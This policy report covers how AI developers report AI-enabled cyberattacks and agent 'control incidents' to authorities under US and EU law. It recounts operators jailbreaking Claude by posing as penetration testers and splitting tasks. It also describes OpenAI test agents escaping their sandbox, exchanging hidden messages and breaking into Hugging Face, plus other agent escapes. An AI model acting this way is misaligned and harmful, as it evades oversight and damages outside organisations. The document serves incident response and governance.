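The checklist would also mislead the person filling it in. Many of its questions are about a malicious actor, including the actor's identity and resemblance to known groups, but a control incident may have no such actor. A responder would need to know whether the agent is still running, whether it has copied itself or left passwords somewhere, what its task was, which barrier it got past, and whether the developer can stop it without destroying the evidence. Two items on the list do help: the agent software in use and the outside systems the model can reach. The developer would have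 to add the rest, perhaps using the October 2026 practices for control incidents, which CISA co-wrote.

CISA also excludes "AI safety topics", by which it means risks to human life, health, property or the environment. It tells companies to deal with those promptly under their own procedures. But an attack on infrastructure can be both a cyber incident and a safety risk. If an intruder changes the chlorine dose at a waterworks, for example, everyone who drinks the water is in danger, so the developer's own procedures should include the waterworks' emergency number.

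### Who does what in the United States

CISA is one of several agencies that a serious cyberattack would involve. A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, divided the federal response into three jobs:

- **Helping victims and protecting other targets.** This job belongs to DHS, which now does it through CISA. In the waterworks case, CISA would advise the engineers on how to remove the intruder and look for other utilities with the same weakness.
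- **Investigating and disrupting the attacker.** The Justice Department leads here, through the FBI. Its agents collect evidence, trace the servers, seize them if a court agrees, and work with foreign police.
- **Supplying intelligence.** The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates this work. The NSA and other services may recognise the attacker from intercepted messages or earlier operations, which helps officials to decide whether a foreign state was responsible.

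These jobs can conflict. CISA will generally want the intruder out of the waterworks that night, even if the FBI or an intelligence service would rather keep watching him. The developer should therefore tell CISA and the FBI before banning his account if it can reach them within minutes, but it should ban him without waiting if he is about to hurt someone.

The NSA also has an AI Security Center, which it set up in 2023 to protect AI systems from foreign states and other attackers. The centre works with companies and publishes advice, but the NSA mainly defends military and intelligence networks and defence contractors. A developer would have good reason to contact the centre if a foreign intelligence service seemed to be stealing a model's weights. CISA and the FBI are the first contacts for a hack of a city waterworks.

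### Counterparts in other countries

An attack through an American company's model may well hit a victim abroad, and the American developer can contact that country's agency directly.

| Job | United Kingdom | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help victims and warn others | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Each member state's computer security incident response team (CSIRT) | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
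| Investigate the crime | National Crime Agency and police | National police, with support from Europol | Australian Federal Police and state police |
| Identify a state attacker | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Member states' intelligence services | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Study the AI system | AI Security Institute | AI Office, which is also a regulator | AI Safety Institute |

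The EU has no single equivalent of CISA. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the national teams, but a developer whose logs show an attack on a French water utility should contact the French team first. In Britain and Australia, the agency that helps victims is part of the signals intelligence service, so the people who receive a developer's report may already know of the attacker. This link to intelligence will reassure some companies and worry others. Australia has tried to ease those worries with a 2024 law that limits how regulators can use what a company tells the Signals Directorate about an incident.

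### The reporting rule for critical infrastructure

The playbook is voluntary, but a 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), will make some reports to CISA compulsory. Organisations in critical infrastructure will have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty depends on a detailed rule, which CISA proposed in April 2024. The agency missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and set a new target of May 2026. Developers should check the rule's current status and wording before relying on the details below.

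The proposed rule would almost certainly cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Information technology is one of the 16 industries that the government designates as critical infrastructure, and the rule would cover any organisation in those industries that is too big to count as a small business. It would almost certainly also cover some smaller companies, such as those that sell software to the federal government. AI is not a designated industry itself, but *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that urges the government to add it, with CISA as the lead agency.

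The organisation that experiences an incident has to report it, so the kind of incident matters more than the kind of company. If a thief copied a model's weights from a large developer's servers, the developer would probably have to report it. If a customer used the model to disable a waterworks, the waterworks would have to report it, provided it was large enough, and the developer would not. The same seems to be true if the developer's AI agent did the damage without being told to. The waterworks would then tell CISA within three days that its pumps had stopped, but CISA might not learn the cause, because the developer who knows it might not report anything.

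### A sharing centre and a clearinghouse

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks, water utilities and other industries already have similar centres, where members warn each other about attacks. DHS would set up the new one with NIST's AI centre and the White House's National Cyber Director to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Developers should leave the new centre out of their response plans until it has staff and an address for reports.

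Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026, is instead a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, many of which AI models now find faster than people can repair them. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it with companies that take part voluntarily. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* predicts an early emphasis on banks, and The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that it includes developers of open-source models. Gold Eagle's software discards duplicate reports, checks the rest and passes valid ones to CISA's existing system for coordinating repairs, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

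Experts told Geller (2026) that the government had oversold the AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse, though it could help organisations decide what to fix first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). The clearinghouse also relies on the 2015 cyber information-sharing law, and industry associations warned in July that a lapse in that law would put the whole programme at risk (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

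A developer might need both channels at once. If the waterworks intruder's code used an unknown flaw in a pump controller, the developer would report the flaw to Gold Eagle or CISA's vulnerability page so that the manufacturer could fix it. The developer would have to report its use against the waterworks to CISA's incident staff.

### How much help CISA can give in 2026

CISA had about 3,400 employees when it published the playbook, six days before a change of president. Some Republican senators wanted to abolish the agency, and its director, Jen Easterly, was about to leave. She told Axios that most of the staff would stay, but by that autumn the workforce had fallen to about 2,540, according to the DHS plan for the government shutdown. The White House has since asked for deeper cuts, and in July 2026 the agency still had only an acting director (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework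 to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

Companies that depend on CISA have felt the effects. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year, and blamed a shortage of staff and money. Industry sources usually favour more spending on cybersecurity, but alerts are easy to count. The drop matters directly to developers because a wide warning is the part of the response they can't provide themselves. The need for warnings has hardly fallen. Federal News Network mentions attacks on water and wastewater systems in several states by late July 2026.

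CISA also has a smaller role in the government's AI plans than the playbook suggests. It was not part of the White House's new AI task force on 2 November, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. Ten days later, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). If the task force creates its own reporting channel, developers will have another contact to keep up to date, and CISA may see fewer of the reports sent there.

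Some efforts go in the other direction. The ANCHOR-CI framework that Edwards describes gives CISA new councils with infrastructure operators for advice and planning, for an initial two years. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force* covers an October proposal for a team inside the agency whose tasks would include identifying gaps in the agency's workforce. The team would have a year to form after the bill became law.

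CISA is still the right agency to call about the waterworks, because no other civilian agency has the same job. But CISA may respond slowly, so the developer should call the waterworks and the FBI at the same time. It should also ask CISA for the name of the person who will decide whether to warn other utilities.

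## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude

The waterworks case is invented, but in September 2025 Anthropic found real customers using its AI model, Claude, to break into other organisations' computers. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published two months later. The incident is a useful example of misuse because the company described both the attack and its response, though it left out most of what another developer would want to know about contacting governments.

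### The attack

Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

A human operator picked each target. Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run code by itself, then looked for weaknesses in the target's network, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. The operators got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the work into small pieces that each looked harmless and spread them over many accounts.

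Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, stressed that people had to build the software that directed Claude, which he called the hardest part of the operation. Once it was built, he thought, an operator with Claude could do the work of about ten people. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers doubted the 90 percent figure.

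The speed of the attack affects whom a developer should call much more than the exact share does. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness. In another, it took two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents, and the operator needed at most 20 minutes to approve the result. By the time an agency reads a report the next morning, the attacker could have carried out several more thefts.

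Claude also made things up. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret. This slowed the attackers down, but it can also mislead the developer's investigators, because a log that records the theft of a ministry's passwords may be wrong.

### Ten days in September

Anthropic's automatic monitoring flagged the activity in mid-September, within two weeks of the first attack the company could confirm. Staff then investigated for ten days, during which Anthropic says it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It published its findings on 13 November. The next day it corrected its web summary, which had given the peak rate as thousands of requests per second when the true figure was often several per second.

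All three steps fell within the same ten days, and Anthropic may not have taken them in the order listed. Elsewhere, the report mentions the authorities before the affected organisations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, used both orders in his written testimony to Congress in December. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Anthropic contacted the authorities or the affected organisations first. The words "as appropriate" also leave unclear whether Anthropic told all 30 targets or only those the group had broken into.

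In testimony printed in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham wrote that Anthropic had shared information about the threat with the US government, which is slightly more specific than "authorities". It is not public which agencies received the information, on what day, or whether they got the attackers' addresses and conversations or only a summary.

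It is also not publicly known whether Anthropic contacted any foreign agency directly. Graham described the targets as systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies", although lawmakers at the hearing spoke of an attack on the United States. CISA would have been the wrong agency to contact first about many of these targets.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for saying so little in September, since an agency might have wanted to watch the attackers without alerting them. This reason was weaker by December, because Chinese intelligence officers would surely have assumed that the FBI knew. If Anthropic had said more then, other developers could have learned which office answered and how fast.

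The 2015 law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information lapsed on 30 September, at about the time the investigation ended, and Congress revived it the day before Anthropic published. Anything Anthropic shared in October went out while the law was not in force. There is no public sign that this delayed a warning, but a developer's lawyers could easily have spent a week deciding whether to share without that protection.

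### The missing indicators

Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses or malicious files, that other organisations could look for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, made this complaint and wrote that existing products could already detect the techniques the report described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who also objected to the lack of indicators. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information but got no answer. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave the company credit for coming forward but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

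Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators "within private circles", meaning technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to release them to the public. Graham said the recipients included other leading AI developers, who could check whether the same group was using their models.

This answers only part of the criticism. A chemical manufacturer with no such agreement got nothing, although chemical manufacturers were among the targets. Judging by Beaumont's point about existing products, details of the attackers' tools, which were mostly standard and freely available, would probably have added little. Server addresses would have been more useful. Even after two months, when the group had probably moved to new servers, a company could have searched its September records for the old addresses and found a break-in it had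 missed. If Anthropic preferred not to publish the addresses, it could have asked CISA to pass them to the affected industries without naming the source, and perhaps it did.

### What lawmakers asked

Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) reported that the House Homeland Security Committee had invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Graham testified in his place on 17 December. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, asked him which division of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) deserved thanks for working with Anthropic. Graham said he wasn't an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. Dale Strong then asked what DHS and CISA can see when someone misuses an AI tool for hacking, and Graham didn't know.

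Graham tests models and doesn't run the team that investigates misuse, so his answers are weak evidence that Anthropic left CISA out. They do show why a written response plan should list agencies and contacts by name, so that a senior employee who doesn't deal with them every week can find them.

Government officials may need the same list. Morgan Luttrell said he asked the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments about protecting communications networks but couldn't find anyone in charge. He said they "hand the football off." A developer that contacts the wrong department first could lose hours being passed between departments.

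Graham asked for "good and quick and sensitive channels" between AI companies and government. When Troy Carter asked whether sharing was happening at a comfortable rate, Graham answered, "It should always happen faster and more." In a later written reply, he recommended that Congress set up formal channels like those for critical infrastructure. Anthropic would benefit from such channels, but the request also amounts to an admission that existing ones are inadequate even for Anthropic, and few developers have better government connections. CISA's playbook, which Anthropic had contributed to, was published 11 months before the hearing and already gave companies a checklist and a shared email address for sending reports. Graham presumably wanted more than that.

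Anthropic also had voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) and the UK AI Security Institute, which Graham listed in a disclosure form for the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). Both agreements cover testing models before release. Through them, Anthropic has contacts who understand Claude but can't remove an intruder from a bank's network.

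Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, criticised the administration for CISA's job losses and for trying during the autumn shutdown to fire the staff who work with companies. The shutdown covered most of the time between Anthropic's investigation and its public report.

### What each recipient could have done

Each possible recipient needed different information from Anthropic's logs.

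| Recipient | What it most needed | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The targets | The systems and accounts that Claude had reached, with times | Change passwords, remove the intruders and check whether Claude's claims were true |
| CISA | The attackers' addresses and methods, and the industries they chose | Help American victims and warn similar organisations |
| FBI | Account, payment and login records, within the legal limits on handing over user data | Seek court orders for records and servers, and build a criminal case |
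| Intelligence agencies | Technical details of the attackers' network and the full list of targets | Compare them with earlier operations and test the attribution to China |
| Foreign cyber agencies | The names of targets in their own countries, plus what CISA received | Reach their own ministries and companies under a name that those would trust |

Contacting the targets was most urgent. In Anthropic's database example, Claude created a hidden account that the attackers could use to return. The company also found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Those teams could continue without Claude, so banning the group's accounts would not have removed them from any network.

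Intelligence agencies could have settled who was behind the campaign, which Anthropic couldn't do in public. SC Media pointed out that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. Klein and Graham later described some of the evidence: the group's network resembled those of earlier Chinese operations, its targets fitted Chinese interests, and its operators kept office hours and took Chinese holidays off. The resemblance between the networks is better evidence than the office hours, which anyone can fake, and an agency that had watched the earlier operations could have checked it.

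The FBI's prospects were more limited because it had little chance of arresting people in China. It could still have looked for rented servers in countries that cooperate with American courts, and those servers might have held records of victims that Anthropic had never seen.

### The order of the calls

A developer in Anthropic's position must first decide whether to call anyone before banning the accounts. A ban tips off the attackers, but delay lets them keep using the developer's product to steal. Since Claude could copy and sort a database in two to six hours, investigators who want to keep watching can't have the full ten days. They should get minutes to make their case, or perhaps an hour if no theft is under way.

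When a group has many accounts, banning them one at a time alerts the group while it can still use the rest. It would be better to spend a short time finding linked accounts and then ban them together, unless one is about to be used to steal data. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, which probably stopped some attacks sooner but may have given the group time to prepare for losing the others.

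The developer should ban the attackers' accounts and, in the same hour, telephone the organisations they have probably broken into. If it calls a day before the ban, the organisations may suddenly change their passwords and tip off the attackers while the accounts are still open. Waiting until a day after the ban gives the attackers that day to use the access they already have. Email is a poor choice because the attackers may be reading it.

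Claude's false claims are a better reason to call early than to confirm each break-in first. A bank can find out in minutes whether a password works, while the developer has no right to try it and may spend days on indirect evidence. The caller only has to say which facts the developer has confirmed and which come from Claude's claims of success.

The developer should tell the national cyber agencies at the same time. No developer's security team can quickly find the right person at each of 30 targets in several countries. CISA can help reach the American companies, but the developer should call each foreign country's agency itself rather than wait for CISA to forward the message.

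The next priorities are the other AI developers, whose models the attackers may use after losing access to Claude, and the organisations that the attackers only probed. Identifying the responsible state can wait a little longer, because the victims have to change the same passwords regardless of who stole them.

### A Russia-linked campaign in 2026

Anthropic has since become more open about technical evidence, though less so about its government contacts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers misuse that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One case involved a group that resembled Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western agencies link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. This time Anthropic published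 indicators that security teams could use, as *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) noted. Anthropic was as vague about notification as it had been in 2025, stating generally that it shared intelligence with "authorities and industry partners, where appropriate".

The targets included Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The natural first agency for a developer to call would be CERT-UA, Ukraine's government computer emergency team. The developer would need to call the companies that run hotel Wi-Fi just as soon, because the hackers had broken into some of them and changed their settings to send travellers to servers the group controlled. Only those companies could change the settings back. The group had also been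 taking over WhatsApp accounts, so the developer would have to warn the diplomats some other way.

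## The Hugging Face intrusion and the reports required by law

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents got out of the environment where they were taking a test of hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers publish and download AI models and data. No human had ordered the intrusion, so OpenAI had no attacker to ban, whereas Anthropic could ban the spies who misused Claude. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

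This control incident has an unusually detailed public record, which makes it a good test of the laws that require developers to report. California and the European Union already had such laws in July, and New York and Illinois will soon have them too. It is hard to say whether any of them applied to this incident.

### The intrusion

OpenAI described the incident in a technical report published on 26 August. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, and on a research model that the company never planned to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would show the models' full hacking ability.

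The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents were involved. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

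The agents were trying to solve their test, partly by finding the answers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The shortest reporting deadline in any of these laws is 24 hours, so a developer could report on time and still be too late to stop an intrusion as fast as this one.

### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
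|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet against the rules | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert inside OpenAI | On-call staff, who advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a software flaw that the agents had used | JFrog, which makes the software |
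| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and contains the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has reported it | Law enforcement and the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the attack affected its data | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A new alert points to unexpected behaviour by agents | OpenAI's incident responders |
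| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and makes contact | Hugging Face |
| By 21 July | OpenAI gives private notice of the incident | The European Commission |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its role | The public |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI, with two exceptions. Hugging Face disclosed the report to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had notified them before it told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

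There is little independent evidence to check OpenAI's dates against. The research firms METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period helps explain how the agents worked together, but it leaves out the warnings of May and June and every call between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

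OpenAI missed several chances to act before the break-in, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." On 5 July its staff took the compromised service offline, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't realize that the agents had been passing messages to one another, and testing resumed two days later.

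Hugging Face was arguably an affected party as early as 26 May, when agents used six access keys that its users had accidentally exposed online and created a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack, and it is not clear whether the team that noticed the internet access also noticed the keys. If it did, calling Hugging Face would have taken almost no effort. Hugging Face could then have cancelled the keys and searched for others, and in July the agents started from 14 more exposed credentials.

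JFrog was the first outside company in the timeline to hear from OpenAI. OpenAI's online timeline lists the notice under 8 July, together with the completed repairs, while the technical report dates it to 6 July. The notice was about a flaw in a product, so JFrog could repair the flaw but had no reason to warn other companies about runaway agents.

The two companies found the connection almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted the moment when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face then mentioned that its own investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. So each company already had some of the evidence when they spoke on 17 July, but OpenAI was calling as a worried customer and neither company made the connection.

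OpenAI's account of its initial response names outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and JFrog, but no public agency. One reason may be that OpenAI first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem, as it said in a September statement published by MeriTalk, and only later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. But even a pure security problem would have justified a call to CISA. The clearest record of anyone contacting a responder comes from the victim, Hugging Face.

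### The American state laws

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that no federal law clearly requires a developer to report a breakout like this. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would, but for now the reporting duties come from state laws.

| Law | Deadline | Recipient | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
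| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| California's SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No, it takes effect at the beginning of 2027 |
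| Illinois' SB 315 | 72 hours | Illinois state authorities | No, it takes effect at the beginning of 2027 |

California has two reporting deadlines, each with a different recipient. Ordinary reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires. When lives are at risk, the developer has to choose an authority that suits the danger. Its staff will have less than a day, so they should choose beforehand. Developers should also get the exact address for Illinois reports from the statute before January.

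All these duties depend on a "critical safety incident". California's definition covers four situations, and New York and Illinois use essentially the same one:

- **Tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury.** Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so this does not apply.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The law reserves this term for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. There is no sign that the intrusion did anything close to that.
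- **Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.** OpenAI certainly lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
- **A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** This has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI would find the last of these hardest to rule out. Its agents got around its controls, and the test was meant to measure their skill at hacking, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI. But getting past a barrier is not necessarily deception, and a lawyer could argue that stealing test answers is weak evidence of a risk of 50 deaths. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has "clearly met that bar", and they are right to include "clearly". A cautious developer would still have reported this breakout.

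The deadlines themselves would have been easy to meet. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this publicly the next day. A 24-hour report would have been due on 21 July, a 72-hour report on 23 July and a 15-day report on 4 August.

Starting the reporting period earlier would have made a bigger difference. On 5 July, staff knew that agents had taken administrator control of a service inside OpenAI. If a law had required them to report that within 72 hours, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the October 2026 federal practices for control incidents, this would count as an incident even though nobody outside the company had been harmed. The state laws don't cover it, because they mostly apply only after somebody is hurt.

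The waterworks example shows how much this threshold matters. If an agent changed the chlorine dose in a city's drinking water, its developer would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority in California. If the agent copied the waterworks' passwords and left, the developer might not have to tell the state anything, even though anyone who obtained them could use them to change the dose the next day.

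One reason to keep the definition narrow is that an emergency office would soon stop reading reports if it received one for every failed barrier in every test. Another is that fear of penalties can discourage disclosure, as Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, warns in Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. His colleague Chris Parker compares AI incidents to product recalls, in which companies find defects that customers can't see. He argues that recalls work when companies have incentives to come forward and face credible consequences if they don't.

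Both arguments are better reasons to treat those who report leniently than to set a high threshold for reporting. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models. If even that doesn't clearly qualify as a reportable incident, the laws will give state officials very little warning of AI incidents.

### The European duty

The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for these models. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure.

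The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, replaces "undue delay" with specific deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes. These deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Type of serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
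| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The deadline is shorter for a cyberattack than for a death, which makes sense because an attack can spread to new victims while the developer is still writing its report. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. OpenAI had told the Commission by then, so the argument has been about whether it had to and whether it disclosed enough.

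#### Whether the incident was "serious"

The Act defines a serious incident by its results. Its list is close to the one in the table but omits cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta write that the Hugging Face intrusion arguably falls outside the definition, since it caused no death, injury, infrastructure failure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has said in guidance that cybersecurity breaches do count, but the guidance isn't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

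The Code makes this dispute less important for the companies that signed it. By signing it, OpenAI promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and a breach that gives an attacker administrator-level control of another company's servers surely qualifies. A developer that has not signed could more easily dispute whether it has to report.

#### Whether the Act covers a test

The second dispute is harder to settle. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the incident therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and that the model mainly responsible was never put on the market.

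However, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear what this means for a model that escapes from a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act does not apply during the test, but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This interpretation is sensible policy, but a court might find that it stretches the Act's wording.

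The Commission has a second argument, based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model is on sale in Europe, so its provider already has reporting duties. OpenAI's technical report supports this argument. One agent running on GPT-5.6 ran code on a Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials, and another read protected data. OpenAI could reply that these agents lacked the safeguards of the version it sells, but the Act regulates the model, and removing an external filter arguably doesn't make it a different model.

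If OpenAI won on both points, a developer would have to report an attack by the weaker, better-guarded model it sells, but not an attack by a more dangerous model in its laboratory. California's SB 53 avoids this problem because it also covers a developer's internal use of a model. According to MLex, European lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the Act needs an update.

#### An uneven record of reports

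OpenAI's practice shows how unclear the reporting threshold is. The company filed an incident report after thousands of its agents took over a German wiki for IT developers in May and posted about 18,000 messages there, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, had discovered the takeover. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the two were in contact, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

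It is hard to derive a rule from these cases, because OpenAI reported both the wiki takeover and the attack on Hugging Face, though the takeover looks less harmful. Developers would save time by sending a short first report whenever an agent affects an outside organisation, rather than trying to guess which incidents a court will eventually decide must be reported. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

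### The AI Office's inquiry

By early December the AI Office had not formally opened an investigation into OpenAI, although several outlets, as well as Fischer and Presta, have written that it did. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The office sent its first such requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission did not identify the recipients until October, when Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models broke into three organisations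 during tests.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then connected the requests to these intrusions. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews article. If OpenAI's July notice was voluntary, the company could decide what to put in it, whereas a report under Article 55 must also cover remedies.

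On 6 November, the office sent both companies further questions about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This was true of OpenAI, which took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to discover that it was responsible.

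The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. If the Commission finds a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may not need to prove a reporting breach, because the same sources say it could treat the incidents as a failure to meet Article 55's separate requirement to assess risks during internal research.

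### Whether the reports reach a responder

Hugging Face needed someone who could identify the attacker, find any other victims and help make sure the intruder was gone. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model and impose fines, but it doesn't remove intruders from networks. The national authorities that enforce the AI Act are generally regulators too. In France, for example, the market regulators are separate from the computer emergency team. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, and its staff know a good deal about cyberattacks on them, but they don't manage the response to an attack.

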